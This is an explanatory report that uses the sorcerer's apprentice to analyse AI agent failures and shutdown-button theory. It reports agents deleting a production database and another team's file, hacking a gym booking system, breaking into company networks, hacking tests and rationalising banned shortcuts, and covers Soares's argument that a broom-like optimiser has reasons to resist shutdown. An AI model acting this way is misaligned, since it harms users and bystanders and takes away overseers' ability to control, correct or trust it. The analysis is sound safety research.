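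The PocketOS case fits Wiener's argument less well than the nine-second deletion suggests. A person who typed the same command would have emptied the volume just as quickly, because Railway's system determined the speed. The agent's contribution was to go from a login problem to a destructive command without a pause in which anyone could object. Schneier and Raghavan argue that the main changes AI brings are that wishes come true sooner and that fewer people need to approve them first. The second change describes the PocketOS case better than the first.

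Speed was more clearly a factor in a later incident. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching could in theory have interrupted it, but at that rate the agent would have deleted more than 4,500 files during ten seconds of hesitation.

### Making the stop automatic

If people are too slow to stop a machine, another machine could do it. Wiener's field has many examples. A thermostat cuts the heating when the room reaches the set temperature. In the governor of a steam engine, two balls swing outwards as the shaft speeds up, and their movement closes the valve that lets in steam. Nobody has to notice or decide anything, so all three delays nearly disappear.

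A device like this would have saved the apprentice, who only needed something to stop the broom when the basin was full. At the bottle factory, a rule that stops the line whenever unsold stock passes 300,000 bottles would cut the owner's loss to a sixth of what it was, even if he didn't know why sales had fallen.

Stock exchanges use a rule of this type. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that they halt trading at a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share averages dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes, reminded Hill of Wiener's driver and wall. People later blamed the chain reaction on computerised trading programs.

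*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same idea to computer security, where a system may have no time to ask permission before cutting off a machine that is leaking data. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions the system may take without waiting for approval and within what bounds, and people review those actions afterwards. The organisation must be able to reverse each of them within a time it can tolerate. The system must wait for approval before doing anything else, even if the delay means it cannot act in time.

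Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by slowing the machine down. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their mind. The same command sent by software took effect at once, and Railway has now given it the same 48 hours. Abdelwahab summarizes the policy as "make the destructive thing slow". Crane needed ten minutes to raise the alarm, so the new rule would have left him nearly two days to spare. The delay also doesn't depend on the agent following written instructions. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own instructions already prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked, and neither prevented the deletion.

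All these devices work because somebody knew what to measure or delay. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener considered "failsafe" engineering, which means designing a machine so that it fails harmlessly. A pump that breaks down by emptying itself is much better than one that explodes. He thought the technique legitimate and useful against dangers that engineers understand, but of very little value against dangers nobody has recognised, because these "do not bear a label on their face". Railway understood the risk of accidental deletion and put a delay on its website, but it had not allowed for an agent that would use a stray key to bypass the website.

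Sometimes people see a warning sign but don't understand it. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A faster off switch would not have shortened that delay of about two months.

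Steps that look harmless one at a time can also add up to harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a criminal taking over an agent that advises people on their money or health. The agent keeps offering sensible suggestions while it gradually steers the user's choices through emphasis and framing. A filter that checks each message for harm would find nothing, because the damage comes from the messages' combined effect.

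Irreversible actions pose a separate difficulty, because even a very short delay in stopping them is too long. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people control such a decision only if they can prevent or limit it before the point of no return. Somebody then has to approve the action first, which brings back the slow human whom the automatic stop was meant to replace. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could seize when it headed for a tree. But his own objection from four years earlier applies to the handle, since it helps only a driver who looks up in time.

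Approval also takes time. *Relic* (2026), which describes people supervising a continuously running organisation of AI agents, found that a clear display helped them grasp the situation faster but did not make them think as fast as the agents worked. Useful work sometimes moved on while the person was still deliberating. The supervisor could pause everything, but a system that pauses for every important decision spends much of its time waiting for its operator. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls this a dilemma, because slowing a system to a pace that people can supervise gives up part of its value. The apprentice could likewise have kept perfect control of the water by carrying it himself, but he would have lost the broom's help.

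The dilemma is milder if people approve only the few actions that they cannot reverse. Crane similarly says that a destructive command should need a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as a reply to a text message. This would have added a few minutes to a routine job at PocketOS. But somebody still has to judge correctly which actions are irreversible. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns that such answers follow patterns in training data and in the conversation, so this one is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. But the mistake it describes is easy to make, and a person who made it too might have approved the command.

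The approver's attention also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people find it harder to intervene reliably as an automated system becomes more capable, and that overseeing it wears down the abilities that oversight requires. An operator who has approved several hundred harmless commands is poorly prepared to refuse a harmful one.

Wiener held that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to check this at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. These companies increasingly use AI to do the building. Each would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If the building time keeps falling and the checking time does not, the company is like the boy in the library, who cannot read as fast as the water is rising.

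## An order carried out to the letter

Norbert Wiener also drew a lesson about literal obedience from the apprentice. Near the end of his 1960 article in *Science*, he wrote that the story is one of many that assume "the agencies of magic are literal-minded". The broom does what the boy told it to do, but his order left too much out. In this report, "literal execution" means carrying out an order as worded or coded, without the limits that the person giving it took for granted.

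### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Wiener's main example of an order carried out literally was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant major comes home from India with a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. A friend takes it from him and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the friend's son works tells the family that the son has died in the machinery. The company, which admits no responsibility, offers them £200. The parents wish their son back, and when something knocks at the door, they use the third wish to make it go away.

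In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener concluded from such tales that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father never said he wanted the money only if his son lived, because no father would think to say so.

Wiener expected learning machines to be literal in the same way. He gave the example of a machine that decides when to fire atomic weapons. Since nobody can train such a machine on real atomic wars, its makers would have to use war games, which have rules for who wins. The machine would then pursue victory under those rules, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. Wiener meant this as a practical warning, since he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea of using one.

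The paw and the broom cause harm in different ways. The family wishes for £200 and receives exactly that amount, but the way the money comes is harmful. The broom fetches water by a harmless method but brings too much. The holy man who enchanted the paw also wanted to prove the folly of defying fate, so the paw is not a neutral tool. Wiener's third story, about a fisherman who frees a genie from a jar, hardly fits, because the genie has sworn to kill whoever releases it. The fisherman survives by flattering it back inside.

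Goethe's broom is only partly literal-minded. The apprentice orders water for the bath without setting an amount, so a servant who kept pouring would be following the order to the letter. But on the broom's second trip the apprentice tells it in plain German to stop, and a literal-minded servant would have stopped. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener attributes a different version to Goethe, in which the sorcerer orders a lazy boy to fill the water butt and the boy gets a scolding at the end. Neither the order nor the scolding is in the poem. The order to fill the butt suits Wiener's argument better than anything in the poem, because any person who heard it would know when to stop.

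People who quote Wiener's advice often leave out its condition. He wrote that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that we have put into it "the purpose which we really desire" and not a colourful imitation. People who can intervene in time do not need a perfect order, because they can correct the machine as it runs. If they cannot inspect its work until it has finished, they have to put every condition into the first instruction.

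He saw how hard that would be when he considered machine translation in *God & Golem, Inc.* A machine that learns to translate needs some way to measure how good a translation is. Wiener suggested having one machine translate a text from English into Danish and a second, independent one translate it back, then checking whether the result was recognisably the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that left every text in English, for example, would pass it. He doubted that linguists could write adequate rules. His best hope was for an expert translator to correct the machine's work as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's. Companies now train language models in a similar way.

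### Arthur Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used as evidence. He answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, in a short piece that repeated Wiener's title and added the words "A Refutation". A machine, he wrote, is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, it produces only what people have put into it. Even a machine that rewrote its own rules or designed a better machine would do so only by following someone's instructions.

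Samuel had some authority on this because his own program could beat him. He had chosen the game, written the procedure the program learned by, and decided what counted as doing well.

Samuel's reply refutes one part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman owners, and had written that the catastrophe of machine rule was coming nearer. Samuel could fairly say that his program, unlike a slave, had no purposes of its own to put before its master's.

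The argument about literal-mindedness still holds, because it never depended on the machine having a will. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner by making bottles, as he programmed it to, and the war machine wins by the rules it was given. Samuel's obedient machine is much like the broom, because if nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, it will not observe a condition that its programmer forgot.

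Samuel allowed that "neural nets", which some researchers hoped to build, might be an exception. Nobody would know these machines' internal connections in detail, so their behaviour would be hard to predict. He saw no immediate threat, because the largest that anyone could make in 1960 was nearer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he wrote that if practical ones ever appeared, as they have in the language models of 2026, people would have to look at them much more closely than he or Wiener had done.

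### Mickey's broom as a computer program

In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares presented a small mathematical model of the broom. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the long-term risks of AI. His subject was alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its operators or users intend, and MIRI published the talk as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares agreed with Samuel that a machine only ever executes its program, and he thought that talk of AI "breaking free" of its code was confused. The broom in his model floods the workshop while following its instructions.

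Mickey Mouse, in this version, enchants the broom by writing a program. He begins with an objective function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, and the broom's task is to make the score as high as it can. The rule has two lines:

- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty

The program goes through the actions open to the broom, predicts what each would lead to, and picks one with a high expected score. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. When the only scores are 1 and 0, it comes to something very simple:

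*expected score = (1 × probability of full) + (0 × probability of empty) = probability of full*

The broom therefore does whatever makes a full cauldron most likely. Soares calls this way of choosing an action "sorta-argmax", because a real machine has no time to examine every possible action and takes the best one it finds.

Mickey's own list is longer. He also scores a full cauldron at 1 and an empty one at 0, but he subtracts 10 points if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone dies. He adds 0.2 if the whole thing is funny. Soares ends the list with "and a whole lot more", which covers everything Mickey would never think to write down.

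An example with invented numbers shows how far the two lists can diverge. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and estimates the probability that it is full at 0.999. The remaining 0.001 covers a slow leak, or the chance that "full" means slightly above the brim. A few more buckets would raise the probability to 0.9999, but with a 50% chance of flooding the workshop.

| Choice | Probability of full | Probability of a flood | Expected score for the broom | Expected score for Mickey |
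|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fetch more buckets | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | −4.0001 |

The extra buckets add 0.0009 to the broom's score. They add the same amount to Mickey's, but a 50% chance of a flood, which he scores as a loss of 10, subtracts 5. He would want the extra buckets only if the chance of a flood were below 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. If somebody might drown, the chance would have to be below about one in a billion. The broom would fetch them even if a flood were certain, because its score doesn't count floods.

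The program makes the same comparison after every round. The next few buckets might raise the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999, a gain of 0.00009. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but the program subtracts nothing for water, effort or damage, so even the smallest gain beats stopping. The broom will therefore work without limit for a score that can never exceed 1. Soares points out that this is easy to miss. The risk of a flood would have been obvious if Mickey had offered a point per bucket, but he offered only one point for one full cauldron. The trouble came from telling the broom to maximise its expectation of getting that point.

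Mickey could try subtracting 0.001 from the broom's score for every bucket. The extra buckets would then lose more points than the 0.0009 they add, and the broom would stop. But the penalty covers only buckets, so if bolting the workshop door made it less likely that somebody would tip the cauldron over, the broom would bolt the door, whether Mickey was inside or out. Adding the line about floods would leave the same problem with whatever Mickey forgot next. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when a score depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The broom's score depends on the water in the cauldron but not on the water on the floor, so nothing in the score keeps the floor from flooding.

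Mickey wanted the broom to fill the cauldron without trying too hard. Soares notes that researchers have divided this wish into separate problems. "Mild optimization" means limiting how hard a system pushes, "conservatism" means keeping it away from bizarre methods, and "impact measures" penalise large side effects. None of these problems had a settled solution when he spoke.

We don't need this mathematics to explain the flood in the film. A broom that repeated "fetch, pour" forever would also flood the workshop, and a float valve would fix the problem. Soares's broom would be harder to fix, because it would try to get round a valve that made a full cauldron less likely. He applies the same argument to a suspend button.

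His broom may also understand Mickey very well. It needs accurate predictions to choose its actions, so a clever enough broom would foresee the flood and Mickey's horror at it, but foreseeing them would not change its choice. Mickey made the mistake when he reduced what he wanted to two lines, and a more intelligent broom would make better predictions without correcting that mistake.

### From written scores to trained habits

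The language models that companies sell in 2026 contain no such two-line rule. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then have it attempt tasks while a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring happens during training, but the habits it produces remain afterwards. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay on agents' misbehaviour, describes a finished model as running a policy that training selected "for scoring well against graders".

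A grader can be as incomplete as Mickey's list. Suppose an automatic test checks a sorting program on three lists of numbers. A model passes if it writes a proper sorting program, but it also passes if it writes a program that only stores and prints the three right answers. If the model tries the second method during training, the training will make it more likely to use that method again. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. NIST, the US government's standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully for this reason.

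A trained model is a better servant than Soares's broom in two respects. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which covers most of Mickey's longer list. Nobody has to tell a current chatbot that the father who wishes for £200 wants his son alive. It also usually stops when the job looks finished, because nothing in its design forces it to pursue the last 0.0009.

The problem is also worse with trained models because nobody can read their aims directly, the way Mickey could read his own program, find the missing line and add it. Developers have to infer a model's aims from what it does, a difficulty Samuel foresaw with neural nets.

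### The agent and the gym waitlist

In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan argue that the old stories still apply. They define a genie as any being that follows the wording of a wish and leaves the wisher sorry, and they include the apprentice's broom, King Midas's golden touch and the golem of Prague. Their modern examples are the database deletion at PocketOS, an OpenAI model that broke into another company to steal the answers to a test, and an agent that booked a gym class. They write that in all three cases the AI completed its task in ways that went against its controllers' intentions.

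The gym case is the closest to an everyday order. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it used a security flaw to book him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. Later, when he was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether it could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply that the booking system never checked who was cancelling a reservation, that it had tested this by cancelling the spot of the person in first place, and that the man was now third. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that when he asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it said it could not add the person back.

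Schneier and Raghavan wrote in September that the agent got someone into a full class by cancelling other people's reservations. In the account Schneier quoted in August, however, the agent removed one stranger from the waitlist, and the user was still two places short of the top. The PocketOS agent also failed to complete its task, deleting a database when it was supposed to fix a login problem.

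The gym agent also departed from the wording of its order. The man had asked whether something was possible. An agent that took him literally would have said yes, described the flaw and waited, which would have prevented the harm. This one took the question as a request, as people do when asked if they can pass the salt, and ran a live test on a stranger. The man said the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful," according to OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

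Schneier and Raghavan had drawn a more useful distinction two months earlier, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, misinterprets the request, for instance by buying a plantation when asked for coffee. A "golem" genie does the right thing but causes harm along the way, for instance by hacking an airline to book a seat on a sold-out flight. They class the sorcerer's broom as a golem, and the gym agent belongs there too, because it correctly interpreted the man's request to be higher on the list.

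User complaints offer rough evidence of the same pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild, the database behind the essay on graders, holds 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, which is also the label that best describes the broom. Destructive actions account for 17.2% and reward hacking for 6.0%, and a report can have several labels. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them. People also seldom post about an agent that did as they asked, so the percentages reflect what users complain about rather than how often agents go wrong. Users lost nothing significant in 40.7% of the reports, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm.

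Schneier and Raghavan don't think better wording will solve the problem. They borrow an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. Every request leaves out nearly all its conditions, and people manage because they can guess the rest. In the September essay, Schneier and Raghavan add that AI can't yet grasp this unstated context. If so, the agents' main failing is still that they misunderstand requests.

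### How often agents cheat

That claim can be partly measured. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test counts how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. In one run, an agent was ordered to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. Like the apprentice's broom, it followed its order and caused harm, deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It finished without filing a report.

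Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's newer Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but they are too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

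A spread of that size is hard to explain by the gap between words and wishes alone. All 20 models received the same incomplete orders, but some nearly always stayed within limits that others broke half the time. A rate of 0.8% is possible even when the orders are in human language. The difference must lie in the models and how their developers trained them, though it is impossible to tell from the figures which part of the training caused it.

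If the 0.8% rate carried over to real work, an agent would cheat on about eight of every thousand jobs. The other 992 would not help someone whose job was among the eight, such as the owner of the 9,100-megabyte file. The rate also doesn't distinguish agents that misread their orders from agents that understood them and cheated anyway.

### Understanding the order and not following it

The UK's AI Security Institute ran tests that leave less room for misreading, because it counted behaviour as cheating only when a model went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five leading models tested did so, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

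Some of the models showed that they knew the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules, but made exceptions for itself that it treated as acceptable. Unlike the broom, these models had received the limit in writing and could repeat it.

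Other cases lie somewhere between misunderstanding and disobedience. When the institute asked the models afterwards about their actions, the models called them wrong less than half the time. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes the model wrote out a rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In such cases the model has the wording of the order right but justifies a convenient reading of it, as people also do. But these rationales, like the PocketOS agent's explanation of its mistake, are weak evidence of what produced the behaviour.

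Changing the order is a more direct test. If agents cheat because nobody told them not to, then telling them should end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no ban on cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed the rest by methods such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer in the testing system's files. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

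About three-quarters of the cheating therefore went away when the order became explicit, which supports much of Schneier and Raghavan's case. But the strictest instructions also carried a threat, so they changed the expected consequences of cheating as well as the meaning of the order, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The remaining 8.5% is hard to attribute to unstated conditions. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a ban than without one. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. That looks like old-fashioned literal execution, in which an agent avoids the method named in the order and finds another, although Kouremetis had also told the models to solve the challenge legitimately.

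Pressure seems to matter as well. *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment in which four models, all older than those in Gray Swan's tests, were given a sorting task. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests that checked their work, even when this was explicitly banned, and they often admitted that they were being dishonest to avoid failing. Those that hacked the tests could have obeyed the ban by reporting that the task was impossible, but they treated passing as the more important order.

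Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, came close to giving agents Mickey's two-line rule. In one of 17 experiments, the agents learned that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rest did the work, although they could have cited the wording as an excuse. In another experiment, agents saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had already rejected, so unlike the broom, they had been shown what their employer did not want, and 34% still cheated.

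Misunderstanding and non-compliance need different remedies. A user whose agent misreads requests can add the missing condition or have the agent ask instead of guessing. An agent that can recite a rule while breaking it may break the next rule too, so its developer has to change its training or somebody has to limit what it can do. Schneier and Raghavan's proposed "genie coefficient" would help distinguish the two problems. They want tests that make an unreasonable shortcut tempting, score Dionysus and golem failures separately, and run the same model with more and less freedom to act. They would also penalize a model that avoided every mistake by stalling or asking the user too many questions.

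Some limits on an agent work regardless of why it goes wrong. The gym's booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's place. If it had checked whose reservation it was, the stranger would have stayed at the top of the list, whether the agent misread the man's question or understood it and didn't care who lost a place.

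## Attempts to stop it that make it worse

Apart from shouting, the apprentice tries only the hatchet, and it doubles the flow of water. The idea made some sense, since breaking an ordinary pump in two would stop it. But the broom moves because of the spell, which evidently works on any piece of the broom that can stand up. Splitting the wood doesn't break the spell, so the apprentice ends up with two water-carriers following the same order.

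For a few lines the apprentice has good reason to think he has succeeded, because a broom lying in two pieces looks the same whether the spell is broken or the pieces are about to get up. Once both halves are running, he sensibly does not strike again, since each further round of blows would presumably have doubled the number of brooms.

Engineers have managed the same thing without magic, and in one case they named the fault after the story.

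### A file sent twice

The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) is a set of rules by which one computer sends a file to another. People mainly used it to start up machines that fetched their software over a local network. The IETF's internet standard *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (RFC 1123, 1989) warned of a serious bug in these rules called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome".

Under TFTP, the sender cuts the file into numbered blocks of 512 bytes. It sends one block, waits for an acknowledgement with the same number, then sends the next. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the sender repeats the block. The original rules also allowed either computer to resend its current message when it received an old duplicate. Both rules were meant to repair losses, but they cause trouble when an acknowledgement is only late, because the sender can't tell a late message from a lost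 one.

Suppose the acknowledgement of block 7 is held up in the network:

| Step | What reaches the sender | What the sender does | What the receiver answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acknowledgement of 6 | Sends block 7 | Acknowledges 7, but the message is delayed |
| 2 | Nothing, and the time runs out | Sends block 7 again | Acknowledges 7 again |
| 3 | The delayed acknowledgement of 7 | Sends block 8 | Acknowledges 8 |
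| 4 | The second acknowledgement of 7 | Sends block 8 again | Acknowledges 8 again |
| 5 | The first acknowledgement of 8 | Sends block 9 | Acknowledges 9 |
| 6 | The second acknowledgement of 8 | Sends block 9 again | Acknowledges 9 again |

The sender goes wrong at step 4. The first acknowledgement has already confirmed that block 7 arrived, but the sender responds to the second by sending block 8 again. That produces two acknowledgements of block 8, which produce two copies of block 9, and so on to the end of the file. In a file of 1,000 blocks, the sender would transmit blocks 7 to 1,000 twice, making 1,994 transmissions instead of 1,000. The receiver would send just as many acknowledgements.

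The file still arrives intact if the transfer finishes. But congestion often caused the acknowledgement's delay, and the duplicates add to the congestion, which delays more messages and may make the whole transfer time out. Without intervention, the fault stays at two copies of everything, closer to Goethe's two brooms than to Disney's army. It ends early only if the network loses one of the duplicates.

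The IETF's fix forbids the sender to resend the current block in response to a duplicate acknowledgement. In the example, the sender does nothing at step 4, so the receiver never acknowledges block 8 a second time and the sender sends block 9 only once. The sender keeps its timer, so it still resends any block that is lost.

*The TFTP Protocol (Revision 2)* (Sollins, 1992), also known as RFC 1350, added the correction to the protocol. A program now sends a new block only in response to the first acknowledgement of the previous block. Block numbers rise by one each time, so the program can tell a new message from a repeated one. Noel Chiappa, who designed the original protocol, made the change.

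Programmers kept writing the bug into new software anyway. Apache's list of software faults includes a TFTP program that violated the 1989 standard by resending data on a duplicate acknowledgement, until a later version fixed it. Garrod (2011) told the mailing list for curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, that its latest version still had the fault, and was puzzled that it had lasted so long when the standard names and prohibits it. Garrod also thought that following the prohibition alone would not really fix curl, which by default waited 15 seconds before resending a block. A sender that ignores duplicates resends lost data only when its timer runs out, so a slow timer causes long delays. The standard therefore requires the waiting time to adapt to the network.

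### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The computers running TFTP made the harmful response because the rules required it, but people chose it at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, while the firm was losing money. The details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

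Knight's router, a program called SMARS, took a customer's order and sent it to the exchanges as one or more smaller orders. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer had the full amount. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the old code was like the apprentice's broom: once started, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled. Seven years passed before anyone activated it.

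In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was to open on 1 August. The code reused a flag, an on/off marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges no matter how many shares it had already traded.

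Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts but could not quickly tell where it came from. Undoing the latest change is a natural first move when a system fails on the day of an update, and in one attempt at a repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Without that code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders set off the fault.

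In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. (A press release from the SEC (2013) calls these 4 million orders, but the formal document counts completed trades.) The trades covered more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. It lost over $460 million on these positions and later paid a $12 million penalty.

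Removing the code clearly spread the fault, but the SEC doesn't say when Knight removed it or how much of the loss resulted. The removal may have caused anything from a small part of the damage to most of it.

A rough calculation shows how risky the move was. Assume that the eight servers shared the orders equally, and call the loss from one faulty server one unit a minute. Doing nothing costs one unit. If the new code is to blame, removing it cuts the loss to zero, and if it isn't, all eight servers go wrong and the loss rises to eight units. With a probability *p* that the new code is to blame:

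*expected loss after removal = (1 − p) × 8*

This is smaller than one unit only if *p* is above 7/8, so Knight's staff needed to be more than 87.5% sure of their diagnosis. Goethe's apprentice risked only doubling the flow with his hatchet, so using it was a reasonable bet if he thought it more likely than not to work.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses whichever diagnosis was right, and nobody would have needed to understand Power Peg first. Knight would have lost some business and annoyed its customers. Instead, it stayed connected while its technicians searched for the cause, and the SEC criticised it for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, triggered when losses or gains passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

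Knight Capital also had emails that correctly identified the fault. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff also did not use the messages to find the fault after the market opened.

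In a smaller accident ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight put new limits on the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### A button the broom has no reason to protect

Knight's router did not resist the people trying to stop it, but Soares argued in his 2017 talk that a sufficiently capable machine might. MIRI's transcript presents Mickey's axe as an attempt to pull the plug and describes its failure as realistic. In Soares's cauldron model, the broom chooses whichever action makes a full cauldron most likely. It can't fill the cauldron if someone switches it off, so if it can predict this, its program gives it a reason to stay on, even without any fear of death or grudge against Mickey.

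Soares concluded that designers have to build such a machine so that it doesn't look for ways to stay on. He added that nobody should run a program that would try to resist being shut down, even if they are convinced that the attempt would fail.

Awarding the broom points for stopping is the obvious repair, but it can give the broom a reason to influence whether the button is pressed, which should be Mickey's decision alone. Suppose the broom gets 1 point for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for being suspended while the button is on. Its expected score then depends on which task is easier. If it has a 0.9 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.99 chance of suspending itself properly, it can expect a higher score with the button on, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. If the two probabilities are swapped, it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed.

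Soares therefore set three conditions for a good suspend button:

1. The operator can switch the machine from its normal task to suspension, for instance by pressing the button.
2. The machine has no incentive to control which of the two is in force.
3. If the machine's normal work could accidentally damage the operator's ability to switch, it has an incentive to prevent that.

He then considered a scoring rule that evens out the two tasks by adding a correction, θ (theta):

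*score with the button off = score for a full cauldron*

*score with the button on = score for being suspended + θ*

*θ = best expected score for filling − best expected score for suspending*

With the numbers above, θ is 0.9 − 0.99, or −0.09. The broom can expect 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9 if Mickey presses the button, and also 0.9 if he doesn't. The rule therefore gives Mickey a switch and leaves the broom indifferent to whether he uses it, so the broom gains nothing by influencing him.

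The rule gives the broom no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the button's wire crosses the floor where the broom carries its water, and the damp is rotting it. If the wire is sound, the broom's expected score is 0.9, whatever Mickey does. If the wire is broken, the broom never receives the signal and keeps filling the cauldron, so its expected score is still 0.9. If mending the wire took long enough to cut the chance of a full cauldron to 0.899, the broom would lose 0.001 by mending it. It has no reason to cut the wire, but it would let the wire rot. Soares explained that the rule amounts to setting the probability of a press to zero, and a machine that plans as if nobody will ever press the button gains nothing from keeping it working.

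A good button needs a machine that is indifferent to whether anyone presses it but still keeps it working. Adding θ makes the machine indifferent to whether the button works as well as to whether it is pressed. Soares said in 2017 that nobody at MIRI had found a way to meet all three conditions together, and he could point to only two papers that had made much progress.

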